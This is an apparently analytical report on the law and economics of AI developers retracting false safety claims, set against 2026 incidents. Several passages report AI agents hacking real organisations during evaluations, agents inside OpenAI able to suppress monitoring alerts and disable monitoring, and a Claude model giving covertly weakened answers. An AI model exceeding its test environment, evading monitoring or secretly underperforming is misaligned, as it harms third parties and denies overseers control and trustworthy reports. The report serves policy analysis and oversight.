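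Delaware followed in the autumn. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. California sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public its experimental tests were run under strict control and constant oversight, so the case is partly a dispute about a safety claim. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company operates. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

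California's attorney general used disclosures that OpenAI had made since the attack in the case against it, while also accusing the company of a lack of transparency. In early October, OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and cited its published reports as evidence of good faith. A company reading the complaint could reasonably conclude that being candid after an incident gives prosecutors more material and earns no visible leniency.

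None of these state actions targeted Anthropic, but on 12 November four advocacy groups sued it, along with Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack. Its other examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data, and its footnotes link both to Anthropic's models. The groups are asking for court orders, so Anthropic faces less in this suit than California is demanding from OpenAI.

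### Victims, press and commentators

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked, supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's first statement. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that four days later he asked for the details of the hack to be released and for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached were working with it to repair the damage, but they remained anonymous and made no comparable public demands. Ordinary customers' reactions are harder to trace, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's disclosures show whether any customers left.

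Anthropic's disclosure drew a mixed response. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* treated the incidents as raising further questions about liability and disclosure standards. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether this was a "real worry or marketing". The suspicion is understandable, because a story about a model breaking into companies also advertises the model's capabilities. In its post, Anthropic also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic, and the September assessment later undercut two of them.

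### Did one disclosure lead to others?

OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic said so, and the programmer Simon Willison drew the same connection in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic then urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The order of events suggests that the earlier disclosures led Meta and Google to look for incidents of their own, but they may instead have heard from a victim or a journalist.

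If disclosures do spread in this way, the first company's disclosure benefits people who have no dealings with it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted learned of intrusions into their own systems because OpenAI had admitted to attacking someone else. In return, OpenAI received only a line in Anthropic's post commending it for publishing its report.

### Why Anthropic's better treatment proves little

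Anthropic fared better with state authorities. The 15 attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, four days after Anthropic had disclosed its incidents. They may have been giving Anthropic credit for looking for its incidents and disclosing them, but they did not say so, and the large difference in harm would also explain their choice. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days. Each Anthropic incident involved models working alone, and in the most serious one they gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

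OpenAI disclosed first, so it had to explain something it called unprecedented, whereas Anthropic could present its incidents as smaller versions of a known problem. OpenAI also had a worse history with the states, at least eight of which were already suing it over ChatGPT's effects on users. Nobody can tell how the states would have treated Anthropic if it had disclosed first or caused as much damage.

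The wiki incident doesn't clearly show how developers are treated when they stay silent about a failure either. It came after the coalition's letter and Alabama's subpoena, so it could not have prompted them. It may have encouraged Delaware and California to act, but both were also responding to the Hugging Face attack. Any penalty that OpenAI eventually pays could be for the attack, the silence about the wiki, or both.

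## What does the law do now to a developer that withdraws a claim?

The state investigations of 2026 were mostly about what AI agents had done. Different rules apply to a developer that has published a false statement, and the people who wrote those rules rarely considered retractions.

Suppose a developer publishes the invented claim from earlier, "Our tests show no meaningful help with weapons", in a system card in January 2027. In June, one of its engineers finds that the automatic grader had been marking dangerous answers as harmless. The model does give meaningful help, so the claim was false from the day it appeared. Nobody outside the company knows. The developer can post a retraction or leave the claim up. The example is set in 2027 because only one of three similar state laws, California's, was in force during 2026, and the other two start in January 2027.

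### California's good-faith exemption

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban probably covers the false weapons claim, but it usually would not cover an inflated coding score.

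The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith and [...] reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so one that sincerely believed its test result but never checked the grader might fail the second. The exemption was a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. The exemption lets a careful developer withdraw the January claim and truthfully say that it broke no law by making it. Otherwise, retracting a material claim about catastrophic risk would have come close to confessing a violation.

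The law is less clear if the developer stays silent after June. On a narrow reading, the developer made the statement once, in January, and a court would judge its good faith as of that date, so it could leave the sentence online indefinitely. On a broader reading, a company that keeps a system card on its website for customers is still making the statements in it, and cannot do so in good faith once it knows that one is false. The exemption's past tense favours the narrow reading. The broader reading fits the legislature's instruction to interpret the act liberally and its stated aim of giving the public timely and accurate information.

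Repeating the claim is riskier on either reading. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report, which can be part of a system card, whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer that restates the January result in its next card makes a new statement that it knows is false. If it leaves the result out instead, nothing in SB 53 clearly requires it to tell readers of the old card that the result was false.

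SB 53 contains no express duty to correct a transparency report after publication, though it does require developers to keep some other information current. A large developer must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and justify it. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, with written updates "as appropriate". A developer that learns more about an incident may amend its incident report.

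California's law also offers no stated credit for withdrawing a claim. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and ties the amount to severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only a large frontier developer has to pay it. The attorney general might treat a prompt retraction as a sign that the violation was less severe, or decide not to sue at all, but neither is assured. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine whether the company retracts a claim.

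The reason a developer gives for a retraction can also help the state. If the developer says the grading was broken, the state can ask whether a reasonable developer would have noticed in January. American courts restrict the use of later repairs as proof of fault, but that protection may not cover a published admission.

A developer that stays silent also takes a risk, because its employees can speak up. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now report materially false statements about a large developer's framework to the authorities. Large developers must also let staff who manage the most serious risks raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, and must normally share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the engineer who found the broken grader used this internal channel, the company's leaders could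 hardly claim later that they hadn't known.

The ban may also discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. One argument in a forum discussion, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, is that saying nothing is safer. Large developers can't avoid the subject entirely, since they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can make those summaries so vague that there is little to retract.

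### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards at that level against deception or sabotage by the model, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

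OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on substitute tests.

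Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor changed the plan before the release. But an admission would have increased OpenAI's legal risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework and, separately, for making false statements about it. The good-faith exemption covers only the statements. OpenAI could defend both its conduct and its claims of compliance by arguing that the text was ambiguous. Retracting a claim of compliance would have given the state evidence of a violation that good faith does not excuse.

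The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. The complaint therefore does not show how California would treat a retraction.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same ban and exemption as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

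Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The enacted version keeps the good-faith exception (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

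New York and Illinois set higher maximum penalties than California for repeated violations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity, and Illinois uses the same figures. A developer already penalized for one false statement therefore risks a larger penalty by admitting another. Neither state's penalty provisions include a reduction for a developer that admits its error.

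Both laws penalise companies for failing to correct false information, but only in a registration filing. Large developers must give each state details of their owners, offices and contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to correct false information in this filing, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the same penalty in Illinois. A company could therefore owe the daily penalty for listing the wrong owners, but not for leaving a false weapons claim online.

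From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, which will make outsiders more likely to discover faults. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section that includes the ban on false statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and the developer must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that expects an auditor to examine its grader has more reason to report the fault first. The auditor could also mention a prompt retraction when explaining what went wrong, although the bill doesn't require this.

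Private plaintiffs may have a limited way to sue in California. Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's SB 53 does not, though it lets only the attorney general seek the civil penalty. California's unfair competition law often lets plaintiffs base a case on the violation of another statute. It is uncertain whether they can do so with SB 53, and the remedies would mainly be court orders and the return of money.

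### The European Union

European rules come closest to requiring the correction. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. If they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, they must update the report and list what changed and why. If the January justification relied on the broken grader, the June discovery would almost certainly require an update.

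But the model report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A developer could correct the claim in its report and leave it unchanged in its system card. The AI Office would then know that customers were relying on a false claim, but the duty to update the report would not by itself require the developer to notify them.

The possible fines are much larger in the European Union than in the United States. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can count as a breach. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice so far.

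Withdrawing the claim should reduce the developer's legal risk, because the Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted. The Commission also considers commitments made under the code. A developer that learned of the fault in June and updated its report within weeks would be in a much better position than one that waited until December.

When national authorities set fines under the AI Act, such as for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, they must consider whether the company itself notified them of the infringement. The article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't list this factor. The Commission could still take a self-report into account when deciding what fine is proportionate, but frontier developers have no explicit assurance that it will.

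### Customers

Consumer protection law covers many claims that fall outside the frontier AI statutes, such as claims about hallucination rates or everyday accuracy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act, without proving intent, against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a developer that relied on a broken test may be liable even if the model turns out to be harmless.

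Regulators have already applied these principles to AI products. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over its claims about how rarely its software, which summarised patients' records for hospitals, made things up. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found the detector to be 53% accurate. Its order required Workado to email customers about the settlement, which amounts to a compulsory retraction.

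A developer that withdraws its claim after five months has still misled customers for that time. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. Instead, it usually gets an order restricting the company's future claims, and the company can be fined for breaking it. The agency has less reason to seek an order against a company that has already stopped making the claim and told its customers. It may also find it harder to sue in federal court, because an appeals court held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that the agency can seek an injunction there only over conduct that is under way or about to happen. The FTC can still use its own administrative procedure for past conduct.

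States can be quicker to demand money. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counts the people a claim reached, the total grows each month the claim stays online. The state's false advertising law covers companies that knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that a claim was untrue. The developer might dispute that it met this standard in January, but not after June. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under a similar law, seeking damages and an end to practices the state calls deceptive. In the August letter about the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General and other state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was either secure or isolated, so some states are already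 comparing safety language with events.

The retraction also has to be visible. The FTC has long held that accurate fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading headline. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a disclosure that took up one paragraph of a 319-page system card. It said the model would give weaker answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. The card had not made a false claim about the practice, but few users would have found the paragraph. A developer that corrects its weapons claim on page 150 of a later document may likewise not have done enough to inform customers who read the original launch post.

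### Investors

Securities law has the clearest American duty to withdraw a false claim. Courts distinguish between a duty to correct and a duty to update. The duty to correct applies if a company made a statement about past or present facts that it believed at the time, and later learns that the statement was already false. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court said that the company must correct such a statement within a reasonable time. A duty to update would apply to a statement that was true when made but became inaccurate because of later events. Courts disagree about whether that duty exists, and the *Stransky* court rejected it. The broken grader falls under the duty to correct, while a new estimate would raise only the disputed duty to update.

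These rules apply only if the claim matters to investors. A general assurance that a company takes safety seriously is usually too vague to count. A specific finding about weapons could count if the truth might delay a release or lead a regulator to intervene. A rating such as "very low risk" is harder to challenge because a court may treat it as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion, such as that it never checked whether its test worked.

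Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company acted knowingly or with severe recklessness. If a developer retracts a claim in June and its share price falls, someone who bought shares in February may sue, but must show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth before that purchase. If the developer stays silent, someone who buys in August has a much stronger case, because by then the company knew the truth. A retraction may cause a price fall and a lawsuit, but it also stops the number of investors with strong cases from growing. The rule also covers private share sales, so it already applies when a frontier developer raises money before a listing.

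A developer that plans to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to recheck its safety claims first. It must file a registration statement, and it is generally liable for a material falsehood in that document when it takes effect, even if the mistake was honest. Suppose the developer had repeated its weapons claim there. It could avoid the liability by correcting the error before the document took effect. A later retraction would not undo the liability and might cause the price fall that investors sue over. By Goldman's account, Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering around the start of June 2026.

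The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, has offered some credit for self-reporting since 2001. In a policy statement known as the Seaboard report, it said it would consider whether a company had found the misconduct itself, reported it promptly, repaired the damage and cooperated. It did not promise a fixed reduction in penalties, and the policy does not bind investors who bring their own lawsuits.

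### Proposals for giving credit

At least one federal bill would tie legal protection to keeping safety documents accurate. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and keep it current. It could lose the protection if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new type of failure. A correction would preserve the developer's existing protection rather than earn it a lower penalty. The bill addresses injuries to clients and patients, not false claims about catastrophic risk.

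In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose something closer to leniency for incident reports. They warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that governments learn about problems "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues". This would not work for the weapons claim, because a retraction has to name the developer and the sentence being withdrawn. They also warn that if a legal duty depends on what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to look less carefully. Similarly, a developer that would be punished for what it finds in June may decide not to recheck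 its grader at all.

### What withdrawing the claim changes

For each body of law, the table compares a developer that retracts the weapons claim in June with one that stays silent.

| Law | Effect of withdrawing on legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Lowers it if leaving the claim online counts as making it again; otherwise gives the state evidence about January |
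| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Unclear | Same wording as California, with a higher maximum for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Unclear at first; more likely to lower it from 2028 | Annual audits will make silence riskier |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Lowers it, if the developer also updates its report to the AI Office | Shorter infringement and compliance with the duty to update |
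| US consumer protection law | Lowers it for the future; leaves past deception open to action | Fewer customers misled, and less need for an order |
| Rule 10b-5 on securities fraud | Lowers it for later share sales; may prompt a suit by earlier buyers | The developer meets its duty to correct |
| Liability for a registration statement | Lowers it before the document takes effect; doesn't remove it afterwards | Honest mistakes count too |

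## When does it pay a company to report its own error?

A developer that knows its weapons claim is false can retract it and take a sure loss, or stay silent and risk a larger one if an auditor, journalist or former employee exposes the error. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1990s, mostly for environmental and safety violations. Their models leave out a lot, but they help show what a reward for retraction would have to change.

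### Confessing at a discount

The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An authority examines companies at random, catches each offender with probability p, and makes those it catches pay a penalty s. An offender that stays silent expects to pay p times s, which is $100,000 if the penalty is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10%. An offender that cares only about its average cost will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than that.

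The discount doesn't encourage more offences, provided the authority sets the lower penalty at exactly p times s. A company thinking of breaking the rule used to face an average cost of $100,000 and now faces a certain cost of $100,000, so it makes the same decision as before. The authority also spends less on examinations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break the rule and each examination costs $50,000. Without confessions, the authority examines 100 companies for $5 million, catches 20 offenders and collects $20 million. With the discount, all 200 offenders confess and pay $100,000 each, which also comes to $20 million, and the authority examines only 80 of the other 800 companies, for $4 million.

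Those 80 examinations find nothing, because every offender has already come forward. But the authority can't stop doing them, since offenders confess only because they might otherwise get caught. A regulator that introduced leniency for AI developers and cut back on audits to save money would soon receive fewer confessions.

The discount should depend on how likely the authority was to find out anyway. An offender who had a 10% chance of being caught gets 90% off the penalty, and one who had a 60% chance gets 40% off. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that someone who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a larger reduction than someone who waits until they have a lot. By the same reasoning, a developer that retracts a claim before anyone has questioned it should get more credit than one that retracts after a reviewer has asked for the data.

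Confessions save the most money when examinations are expensive, as audits of frontier developers are likely to be, but save little when the enforcers would be there anyway, like police officers watching a road. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire auditors every year whether or not they have confessed, so a retraction there may not reduce the cost of auditing much.

A company might also confess to something small to distract from something worse. When offences differ in seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell would have the authority stop examining only the companies that admit to the most serious offence. It would still examine those that admit to lesser ones, though less often than those that admit to nothing. A developer that lowers its reported coding score by half a point should therefore still be subject to checks on its weapons claims.

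Early confession has a further benefit if the damage can still be repaired. In the model Innes (1999) presents in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, polluters that report themselves always clean up when the benefits justify the cost, whereas the others clean up only if the authority catches them. Innes also found that the state can threaten firms that don't report with stiffer penalties at no extra cost, and so deter as many violations with less enforcement.

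Cleaning up a false safety claim mostly means telling the people who relied on it. If outsiders would have taken two years to discover the broken grader, a retraction now gives a hospital two more years to add its own safeguards or choose another model. The benefit is largest for claims that people still use to make decisions, and much smaller when the developer has already withdrawn the model from sale.

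### Adding the commercial loss

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, an offender loses only the penalty. A developer that withdraws a safety claim may also lose customers, have to postpone a release or face lawsuits from investors, and a regulator can't waive those losses. To include them, let k be the commercial loss from withdrawing the claim oneself, K the commercial loss if others expose it, and r the penalty after a self-report. Retraction costs k + r for certain. Silence costs s + K, but only with probability p. The developer therefore does better to retract if

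k + r < p(s + K).

A company gains by reporting its own error only if the chance of outside discovery exceeds (k + r) / (s + K). The term r equals s without leniency and falls to zero with full leniency.

The table uses invented costs for two false claims and gives the chance of outside discovery above which the developer retracts each one. The minor claim matters to few customers, so withdrawing it costs $1 million and exposure costs $10 million. The major claim supports several large contracts, so withdrawing it costs $20 million and exposure costs $30 million. A fine of $1 million is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, and $30 million is the EU's maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of $1 billion.

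| Penalty rule | Minor claim (k = 1, K = 10) | Major claim (k = 20, K = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine for anyone | 10% | 67% |
| $1 million fine, no leniency | 18% | 68% |
| $1 million fine, waived after a self-report | 9% | 65% |
| $30 million fine, no leniency | 78% | 83% |
| $30 million fine, waived after a self-report | 2.5% | 33% |

For the minor claim, waiving the $1 million fine lowers the chance of discovery above which retracting pays from about 18% to 9%. The waiver changes the decision only if the developer thinks its chance of discovery lies between those two figures. Below 9% it stays silent anyway, and above 18% it would have retracted without the waiver.

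Leniency here mostly offsets the fine's own tendency to discourage confession. With no fine, the developer's threshold for retracting would be 10%. A fine that is the same whether a developer confesses or gets caught discourages confession, because confessing makes the fine certain. Larger fines discourage it more. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and a fine of that size would raise the threshold for the minor claim to 31% without leniency but lower it to 8% with a full waiver. A state that raises its penalties without a discount for developers that confess may therefore get fewer retractions, although the higher penalties could still make developers more careful about what they publish.

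For the major claim, waiving the $1 million fine lowers the threshold only from about 68% to 65%, because the fine is small compared with the $20 million the developer still loses by retracting. The incentive to self-report would be stronger if the regulator threatened a much larger fine and waived it for self-reports, or if customers reacted less harshly to a retraction. If large buyers agreed not to cancel contracts over a prompt retraction, and this halved the developer's loss to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 35% even if the developer still paid the full $1 million fine.

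A regulator could also raise the chance of discovery. If outsiders have only a 5% chance of finding the fault, neither developer in the example retracts under a $1 million fine, even with full leniency. An audit that raised the chance to 20% would persuade the developer with the minor claim to retract even without leniency, but not the developer with the major claim.

With a 50% chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, silence about the major claim costs a developer $15.5 million on average. To make retraction cheaper than silence, the state would have to waive the fine and pay the developer more than $4.5 million. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) warn in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a firm paid to report its own wrongdoing might encourage the wrongdoing in order to profit from both the offence and the report. A developer could publish a flattering claim, win contracts and later collect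 a reward for withdrawing it.

Some corrections make a model look safer, such as Anthropic's change to a summary rating in June 2026. For these, k is negative, so a company has reason to publish them without any reward.

### Whether to look for errors at all

So far we have assumed that the developer already knows its claim is false. In the invented case about weapons, it knew only because an engineer rechecked the grader, and the developer could have chosen not to recheck it.

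Under strict liability, a firm pays for its employees' offences however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring employees saves the firm money by reducing offences, but it also uncovers offences that the authorities might never have noticed, and the firm then has to pay for those. If these extra penalties exceed the savings, the firm does better not to monitor at all. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman develop the argument.

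Arlen and Kraakman therefore distinguish prevention, which makes offences harder to commit without making them easier to detect, from policing, which makes detection more likely. Strict liability generally encourages prevention and can discourage policing. Their analysis concerns deliberate offences, though they say it extends with some changes to accidental ones. A developer that finds a broken grader before publishing a safety claim can fix it and owes nobody anything. If it finds the same fault five months after publication, it has a false claim to explain. The analysis therefore suggests that a large fine for false claims should make developers check more carefully before a launch, but may make them less willing to check again afterwards.

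For the minor claim, suppose outsiders would expose the error 10% of the time if the developer never rechecked. If the claim is false, not rechecking then costs the developer an average of $1.1 million. If it rechecks and finds the fault, records and employees could reveal what it knew, so suppose the chance of exposure rises to 40%. Staying silent would then cost an average of $4.4 million. Retracting would cost $2 million, including a $1 million fine, so the developer would retract but would have been better off not rechecking. If the regulator waives the fine, retracting costs $1 million, which is $100,000 less than not rechecking. If one claim in five is false, the average saving is $20,000 per claim, so a recheck is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

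Leniency doesn't help with the major claim. Not checking the claim costs a developer $3.1 million on average. A developer that finds the fault would choose silence, at $12.4 million, over a retraction that costs at least $20 million. Both are much worse than not knowing, so the developer has a strong reason not to look. These figures leave out what it learns from a recheck, such as how to avoid the same fault next time, and the larger penalty it might face for knowingly leaving a false claim online.

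Arlen and Kraakman would deal with this by setting a high penalty and reducing it for firms that monitor themselves, investigate and report what they find. These firms would still pay a substantial amount, so that they bear the cost of the harm they cause. Making part of the penalty depend on whether the firm looked for problems also makes its promises more credible. A developer can sincerely promise to recheck its tests every six months but later have good reason to break the promise, and its employees know this. They have more reason to believe the developer will do the check if skipping it would mean losing the reduction.

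A duty to disclose test results can also discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a seller that publishes no results has tested its product and disliked what it found, so the seller has to test and publish. When the law requires sellers to disclose every result, buyers assume that a seller that publishes nothing has not tested, so it can avoid testing without buyers suspecting a bad result.

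*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) gives two reasons why, when tests cost money, a duty to disclose the results makes testing less valuable to the seller. The seller can no longer hide a bad result, and not testing does less damage to its reputation. Consumers learn more from each test but get fewer tests, so they could be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure.

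Less testing is not always harmful. In Shavell's model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation because people spend money to gain an advantage in the sale, and mandatory disclosure for sellers is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this result depends on sellers capturing the product's whole value to buyers, which gives them the right incentive to investigate. But if an AI developer's weapons test prevents an attack, most of the benefit goes to people who have never bought anything from the developer, so the developer will probably test too little even before a disclosure duty discourages testing further. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* also shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers usually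 do.

Enforcing the duty more strictly can discourage firms from testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that can pay for a test, hide a bad result and risk a fine. Stricter enforcement made the firm less likely to hide a bad result but also less likely to run the test, and in some cases the largest possible fine was not the best one. By contrast, Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, where offenders already know what they have done, favours the largest fine available for those who stay silent. Regulators of safety claims have to consider both concealment and avoided testing, because a fine large enough to make leniency attractive may also make developers afraid to test.

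Inspections also make hiding a bad result more profitable for a firm that gets away with it, because the public trusts a silent firm more when inspectors find nothing. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. It is a particular risk with brief audits that rely on what the developer tells the auditor, because these may reassure customers without finding much.

### What customers can infer from silence

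If customers treated silence as bad news, developers would have to disclose their errors even without a reward. Polinsky and Shavell trace this argument, known as "unraveling", to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who made it separately in 1981. Suppose five sellers know that the quality of their products is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume an average quality of 3. The sellers with 4 and 5 then gain by revealing their quality. Buyers now assume that the remaining three average 2, so the seller with 3 reveals its quality too. The average falls to 1.5, the seller with 2 follows, and buyers know that the last silent seller has the worst product.

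Real sellers still often stay silent, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the reasons as one of the field's key theoretical questions. Disclosure may be expensive. Firms may also prefer less informed customers, since Hotz found that better information can make customers more sensitive to price and force competing firms to charge less. But the most important reason for AI is that the seller may not know how good its own product is. If buyers can't tell a developer that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result, they can't assume the worst about either. They trust silent developers somewhat less, but a developer with a very bad result still gains by hiding it.

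Dahm and colleagues use the example of the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck voluntarily withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of these dangers before the withdrawal. A regulator that looked only at the withdrawal might have given the company credit for candour.

The argument works even less well for retractions than for test results. In the example with five sellers, the best ones speak first, so silence gradually becomes a bad sign. With retractions, a developer whose claims are all sound has nothing to retract, so it is as silent as one that hides a false claim. Customers therefore have no reason to treat the absence of a retraction as bad news, and they may think worse of a developer that publishes one. Silence could become a bad sign if developers regularly confirmed, with evidence, that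 they had rechecked their earlier claims, because a developer that stopped confirming one would then attract questions.

Developers also choose which tests to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers decide what information to produce, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. "No meaningful help with weapons" is a pass/fail result. Customers can't see from it how close the model came to the threshold, so they can't judge whether a small grading error would have changed the result.

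### Where AI developers don't fit the models

In these calculations the developer knows its chance of exposure. Real developers can only guess, since there have been few cases and outsiders' tools for finding mistakes are improving. Kaplow and Shavell list misjudged risk among the reasons offenders don't confess. A developer that puts the chance at 5% when it is really 25% will stay silent about the minor claim even with full leniency.

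Developers may also know more than the regulator does about their own risk of being caught. Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, studied offenders who learn this risk after the offence and can then decide whether to confess. Suppose, leaving commercial losses aside, that half of all errors have a 2% chance of exposure and the other half have a 30% chance. The average is 16%, so a regulator that can't tell them apart sets the penalty at $160,000 for self-reported errors, instead of the $1 million it charges for exposed ones. Developers with well-hidden errors stay silent and expect to pay $20,000. Those with easily exposed errors confess and pay $160,000 instead of an expected $300,000. The average expected penalty falls from $160,000 to $90,000, so developers have less reason to avoid errors, and the regulator still doesn't hear about the well-hidden ones.

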